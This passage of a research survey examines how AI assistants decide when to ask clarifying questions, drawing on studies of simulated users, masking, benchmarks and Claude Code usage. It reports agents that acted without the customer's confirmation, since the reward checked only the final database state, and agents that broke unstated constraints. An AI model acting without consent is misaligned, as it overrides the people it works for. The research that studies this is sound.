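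On the Meta-World benchmark of robot-arm tasks, MetaBFM trained on 45 tasks and then failed on all five held-out ones, whether it followed rewards or inferred z. The researchers then added a simpler new goal to all 50 environments, reaching a hidden position that the arm had already visited while exploring. Inferring z worked on this goal and continued to improve with experience, while following rewards succeeded barely more often than chance. MetaBFM could pursue a new goal if it already knew the required movements, but it could not learn a new manipulation skill at test time.

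MetaBFM learns from a critic and stored experience, so its results do not directly test the policy-gradient methods used on language models. It also receives numerical rewards at test time and infers the goal from them. A user who asks for a flight provides no such rewards, so an assistant would have to infer the goal from the user's words and corrections.

### What predicts transfer

In these experiments, the best predictor of whether a policy adapts to a change is whether training varied the same thing. In ColorGrid, training on many arrangements could not make up for training on few reward functions. The walker, trained with 10,000 bodies, still could not follow a new reward without a separate way to infer it. For an assistant, training has to vary what users want when they send the same request.

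Adding training tasks helps less if they are unrelated to the ones that matter. Liu analyses training on a broad set of tasks and testing on a narrow part of it, and finds that the guaranteed upper limit on error improves little, and may even get worse, when the added tasks are only weakly related to the target. A worse limit does not prove that performance falls. Tajwar and colleagues expect that adding more task groups will continue to improve transfer. Both views can hold if the new groups require the same skill of narrowing down possibilities, but similarity between tasks is harder to recognise before a test than after it. Mastermind appears to require that skill, yet PAPRIKA hardly improved performance on it.

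Transfer also depends on what the new task requires of the policy. A policy can reach a new goal that requires only familiar actions, as the hidden positions in Meta-World show. An assistant has an advantage here because a language model can already phrase a question about almost anything. But the decision to ask may not transfer, because it depends on how uncertain the policy is about the user, and a policy with too narrow a prior will not ask.

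Developers can make such a prior less likely by varying the population of users, not just individual users. Suppose that 95% of users want A in half the training populations, and only 50% do in the other half. If the policy keeps its memory from one user to the next, the population becomes part of the hidden task, and asking the first few users what they want reveals which kind of population they come from. At least for the kinds of population included in training, the best policy is then Bayes-adaptive about its own prior for the same reason that it is Bayes-adaptive about one user's goal.

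## From simulated users to real ones

A developer who wants to vary what users want during training needs users who can reply to the policy. Recorded conversations include only the answers to questions somebody asked at the time, so they can't supply replies to the policy's new questions. Training also takes many conversations, and one of the runs described below used 7,680. Recruiting people for this is slow and expensive, so most developers prompt another language model to play the user.

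### The simulator as part of the prior

A language model that plays the user becomes part of the environment, as does any fixed model of the person in an assistance game. The policy learns which goals are common and how someone with a given goal talks. An ideal policy would use both to update its belief about the user's goal, so it would come to rely on the simulator's habits. A model with a written goal in its prompt has a clear goal that it seldom changes, and it answers fully however long the conversation runs.

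These habits can make the policy ask too little or too much. If the simulated user explains everything in the first message, the policy has nothing left to ask and learns to act at once. If the user always answers, a question looks more valuable than it will be with real people. For the user who wants A with probability 0.7 and whose answers are 90% reliable, a question is worth 0.20 if it is always answered. If 40% of real users ignore the question, regardless of what they want, and the assistant then guesses A, asking succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82, and the question is worth only 0.12. With a penalty of 0.15 for asking, a policy that learned from users who always reply would still ask, and would earn 0.67 instead of the 0.70 it could get by guessing.

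In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured how closely simulated users resemble real ones. They counted a conversation as natural if at least one of three detectors rated the user's messages more likely human than not. GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted to play users, stayed on task but wrote polished, exhaustive messages, and only 10.2% of its conversations counted as natural. Models fine-tuned on real users' messages sounded more natural but often left out part of the goal, which can make the assistant look at fault. The team trained its own simulator, UserLM-2.0, with rewards for both staying on task and sounding natural. 46.2% of its conversations met all the criteria, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator.

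Replacing real users with simulated ones changes an agent's measured success rate. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of customer-service conversations with real users and in 82.4% to 84.4% when one of three frontier models played the user. When either of two small models without special training for the role played the user, the success rate was about 15 points lower than with real users.

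### Training with users who say less

One remedy is to make the simulated user less forthcoming. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this without changing the user's goal or knowledge. It split each reply into sentences and, with a fixed probability, replaced each sentence with a marker for inaudible speech. The simulator had no information about what the agent had missed. The agents were Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on two benchmarks, τ²-bench (shop customer service) and ToolWOZ (travel and restaurant bookings). The table shows success rates for the 4B model.

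| Training | τ²-bench, full replies | τ²-bench, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| GRPO, full replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| GRPO, 40% masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |
| STAGPO, 40% masked | 51.0% | 42.7% | 87.1% | 81.5% |

Training with GRPO on masked replies did not make the agent better at handling them. A Bayes-adaptive policy would do at least as well as any other policy with the users it was trained on. Bao and colleagues' method, STAGPO, reached 81.5% on ToolWOZ with the same users, 6.7 points above GRPO, so GRPO had apparently not found the best policy. This gap alone is not conclusive, because the 4B results come from single runs and three runs of one configuration differed by up to 6.1 points. But with the 2B model, all three STAGPO runs beat every baseline.

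In STAGPO, the agent writes down before each action what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. The training program compares turns from different attempts when their notes describe the same situation, and gives more credit to the turns that led to success sooner. On ToolWOZ with masked replies, the 2B model scored 76.8% with STAGPO, but only 60.1% when it wrote the same notes and was trained with ordinary GRPO. The benefit therefore came from crediting individual turns, as it did with ECHO, but STAGPO does this without computing a posterior.

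Asking more questions did not by itself improve success. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made the 4B agent ask five times as often after a masked turn on ToolWOZ, but success changed by at most two points. Bao and colleagues also copied 150 conversations at points where masking seemed to have removed a needed detail. Restoring the lost reply raised the reward by 11 points. Asking the user once to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% in the 105 cases that an audit confirmed. Asking after every masked reply recovered only 12%.

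The agents kept behaving as they had in training when conditions changed. On τ²-bench, the 4B policy trained with masked replies drew 28.7 sentences per conversation from users whose replies arrived in full, compared with 19.1 for the policy trained on full replies. It kept collecting repetition it no longer needed. More worryingly, when masking hid the customer's "yes", the policy trained on full replies went ahead 78% of the time, compared with 18% for the untrained model. The reward checked only the final state of the database, so training gave the agent no reason to wait for permission.

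Masking makes the problem easier than it is with real customers, because the marker shows that something is missing, while a customer who forgets to mention a detail gives no sign of the omission.

### Simulators that learn from people

Phan and colleagues instead trained a simulator, MIMESIS, to behave more like real users. They trained it first on 21.2 million examples of what people wrote next in conversations, then on 2,155 conversations in which people had also recorded their reasons and reactions. From these records they derived 13 awkward behaviours. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated (285 cases). Adding requirements after the assistant had made progress came next (94), and in 78 cases users refused to answer a clarifying question or answered only part of it. Phan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the simulator for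 showing an assigned behaviour naturally and at a plausible moment.

The team trained agents with either GPT-5.5 or the 9-billion-parameter MIMESIS as the simulated user, then tested them in eight environments with nine other simulators. Agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5, and scored higher with all nine simulators. Their average rose to 31.1 when a coaching model also turned the simulator's private thoughts into advice during training.

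This is good evidence that training with more realistic users produces a policy that copes better with unfamiliar ones. But all nine test users were language models, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain would remain with people. In the customer-service comparison, the success rate with specially trained simulators was within 10.3 points of the rate with real users, but an agent could have similar averages with both and still fail on different tasks. The scores also do not show whether the agents asked better questions.

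### What deployed agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a check on these experiments from real use. It covers 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than people's interruptions did. The software company Cosmic puts the rates for the most complex tasks at 16.4% of turns for questions and 7.1% for interruptions. Experienced users interrupted more often than new ones, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%.

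Only some of Claude's stops were about an unclear goal. Claude classified the reasons itself, attributing 35% of its stops to offering a choice between approaches, 21% to gathering diagnostic information or test results, and 13% to clarifying vague or incomplete requests. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and a question from Claude might have helped in some of these cases. In another 5%, users changed the requirements partway through, which simulated users seldom do.

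Claude may ask more often on complex tasks because it is more uncertain, but these tasks also involve more choices to present and more approvals to request. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, so we can't conclude from the data that rewards for finished work taught it to ask.

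In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled what the agent was told. They adapted 48 computer tasks and wrote one complete version of each and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models in each of four harnesses, the programs that assemble a model's context and run its tools. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent completed the task and respected every constraint in the complete version.

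| Request | Completed | Respected constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success if questions were answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
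| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask was scored as not completing the task. For the last column, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete request. This assumes that an answer would have supplied all the missing information.

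Missing constraints are the most troubling case. The agents finished as often as they did with a complete request, but every finished run broke a rule. They asked too rarely for answers to have made much difference. The test is severe because it holds agents to rules that nobody told them. Still, an agent's decision to ask before opening a protected file depends on the probability it assigns to a hidden restriction, and these agents mostly acted as if there were none.

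The choice of harness affected how often agents asked questions more than the choice of model did. Averaged over the incomplete requests, the same five models asked questions in 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw also raised the success rate of DeepSeek's larger model by 8.6 points but lowered that of GPT-5.6-Sol by 8.1.

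### When an answer comes too late

An agent that works for a long time has to decide when to ask as well as whether to. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express the trade-off as a bound,

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) · (1 − C(t))

where C(t) is the share of the actions up to time t that depended on the missing information. An answer cannot improve work that the agent can no longer undo. To measure the effect, they took 84 incomplete versions of tasks from an existing collection, LHAW, and supplied the missing information at a fixed point in the agent's work. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Input" means missing information about which data to use.

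| Missing information and benchmark | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas (tool use) | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro (code repair) | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
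| Goal, TheAgentCompany (office work) | 12% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 20% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, and that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. The first conclusion fits MCP-Atlas, where tasks take only 6 to 20 actions. On SWE-Bench Pro, answers helped even 90% of the way through, although some of those tasks took a single action, so the timing couldn't vary. The groups are also small, and the first row is based on 18 combinations of model and task. It is safer to conclude that early answers are usually better, by an amount that depends on the work.

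In a separate test on TheAgentCompany, three models could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues consider both of these times late for questions about goals. But supplying the goal did not help at any point on this benchmark, so the results cannot show when the models should have asked. A Bayes-adaptive agent might also wait to ask if its early work could reveal the answer.

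### Whether models ask when they are unsure

Testing whether models ask questions when they are uncertain requires tasks whose difficulty can be controlled. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which a speaker describes one of three grids of coloured squares and a listener has to pick it out. The choice is harder when the grids are more similar. Each model first chose without asking questions, and was then told to ask for clarification when uncertain.

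GPT-5-mini asked in 6% of the easy rounds and 17% of the medium and hard ones. In the first experiment, it had chosen correctly in 91% of all rounds but in only 71% of those where it later asked, so it tended to ask where it was more likely to be wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked in about a quarter of the rounds regardless of difficulty, and the 7B version almost never asked.

One of the researchers then answered the 116 questions from the 72B model. Only 42% of the questions were relevant to the choice. With the answers, the model's accuracy in those rounds was 74%, slightly below the 78% without them. The questions had no measurable value for this model, and a Bayesian agent that knew it used answers this poorly would not have asked them.

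### Telling Bayesian questions from habitual ones

How often an agent asks questions is therefore poor evidence of how it decides. Bao and colleagues raised the rate fivefold with one instruction, and Huang and colleagues found that it more than doubled when the harness changed. Demonstrations can also teach a model to ask, and some reward functions give credit for the question itself.

Two assistants can ask questions equally often and still differ greatly in quality. Suppose that A and B are equally likely in 30% of requests, and that A has a probability of 0.95 in the rest. Answers are 90% reliable, and each question reduces the reward by 0.10. An assistant that asks only about the ambiguous requests earns 0.905 on average. One that asks about a random 30% of all requests, and follows the answers, earns 0.811, slightly less than the 0.815 it would earn by never asking.

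Better tests change one feature of the situation and check whether the decision changes as it should. Let S be the reward for the right action, p the probability of the likelier goal, r the reliability of the answer and c the penalty for asking. An agent that may ask one question should do so when

S · (r − p) > c

and a question has no value when p is at least r. The table starts from a case where asking is right and changes it.

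| Situation | S | p | r | c | Value of the question | Should the agent ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Clearer request | 1 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | No |
| Less reliable answers | 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.05 | No |
| Higher penalty | 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 | No |
| Higher penalty and higher stakes | 10 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 2.00 | Yes |
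| High stakes, but no answer would change the action | 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | No |

The last row is the most demanding test. An assistant that works out what the answer is worth would not ask there, but one that asks whenever it is uncertain would, and so would one that has only learned to be careful when the stakes are high.

Researchers have run some of these tests. Ali and colleagues varied uncertainty, and GPT-5-mini passed in part. Dong and colleagues varied the stakes when they tested their explicit calculation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues changed the alternative to asking by letting users correct mistakes, and REVOIR's value-of-information calculation responded as it should. Bao and colleagues used masking to make replies less reliable, which gave the agent a reason to ask less, but masking also removed information the agent needed, which gave it a reason to ask more. The studies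 of Claude Code, AM-Bench, clarification timing and reference games did not vary the stakes, the penalty or the reliability of answers while keeping the request the same.

An assistant that passed every test would be Bayes-adaptive in its choices, but a developer could not tell from the tests which stage of training taught it to make them. To attribute the behaviour to outcome rewards, the developer would have to run the same tests on the model from before and after training on those rewards, with the same prompt and harness, and then repeat them with human users.
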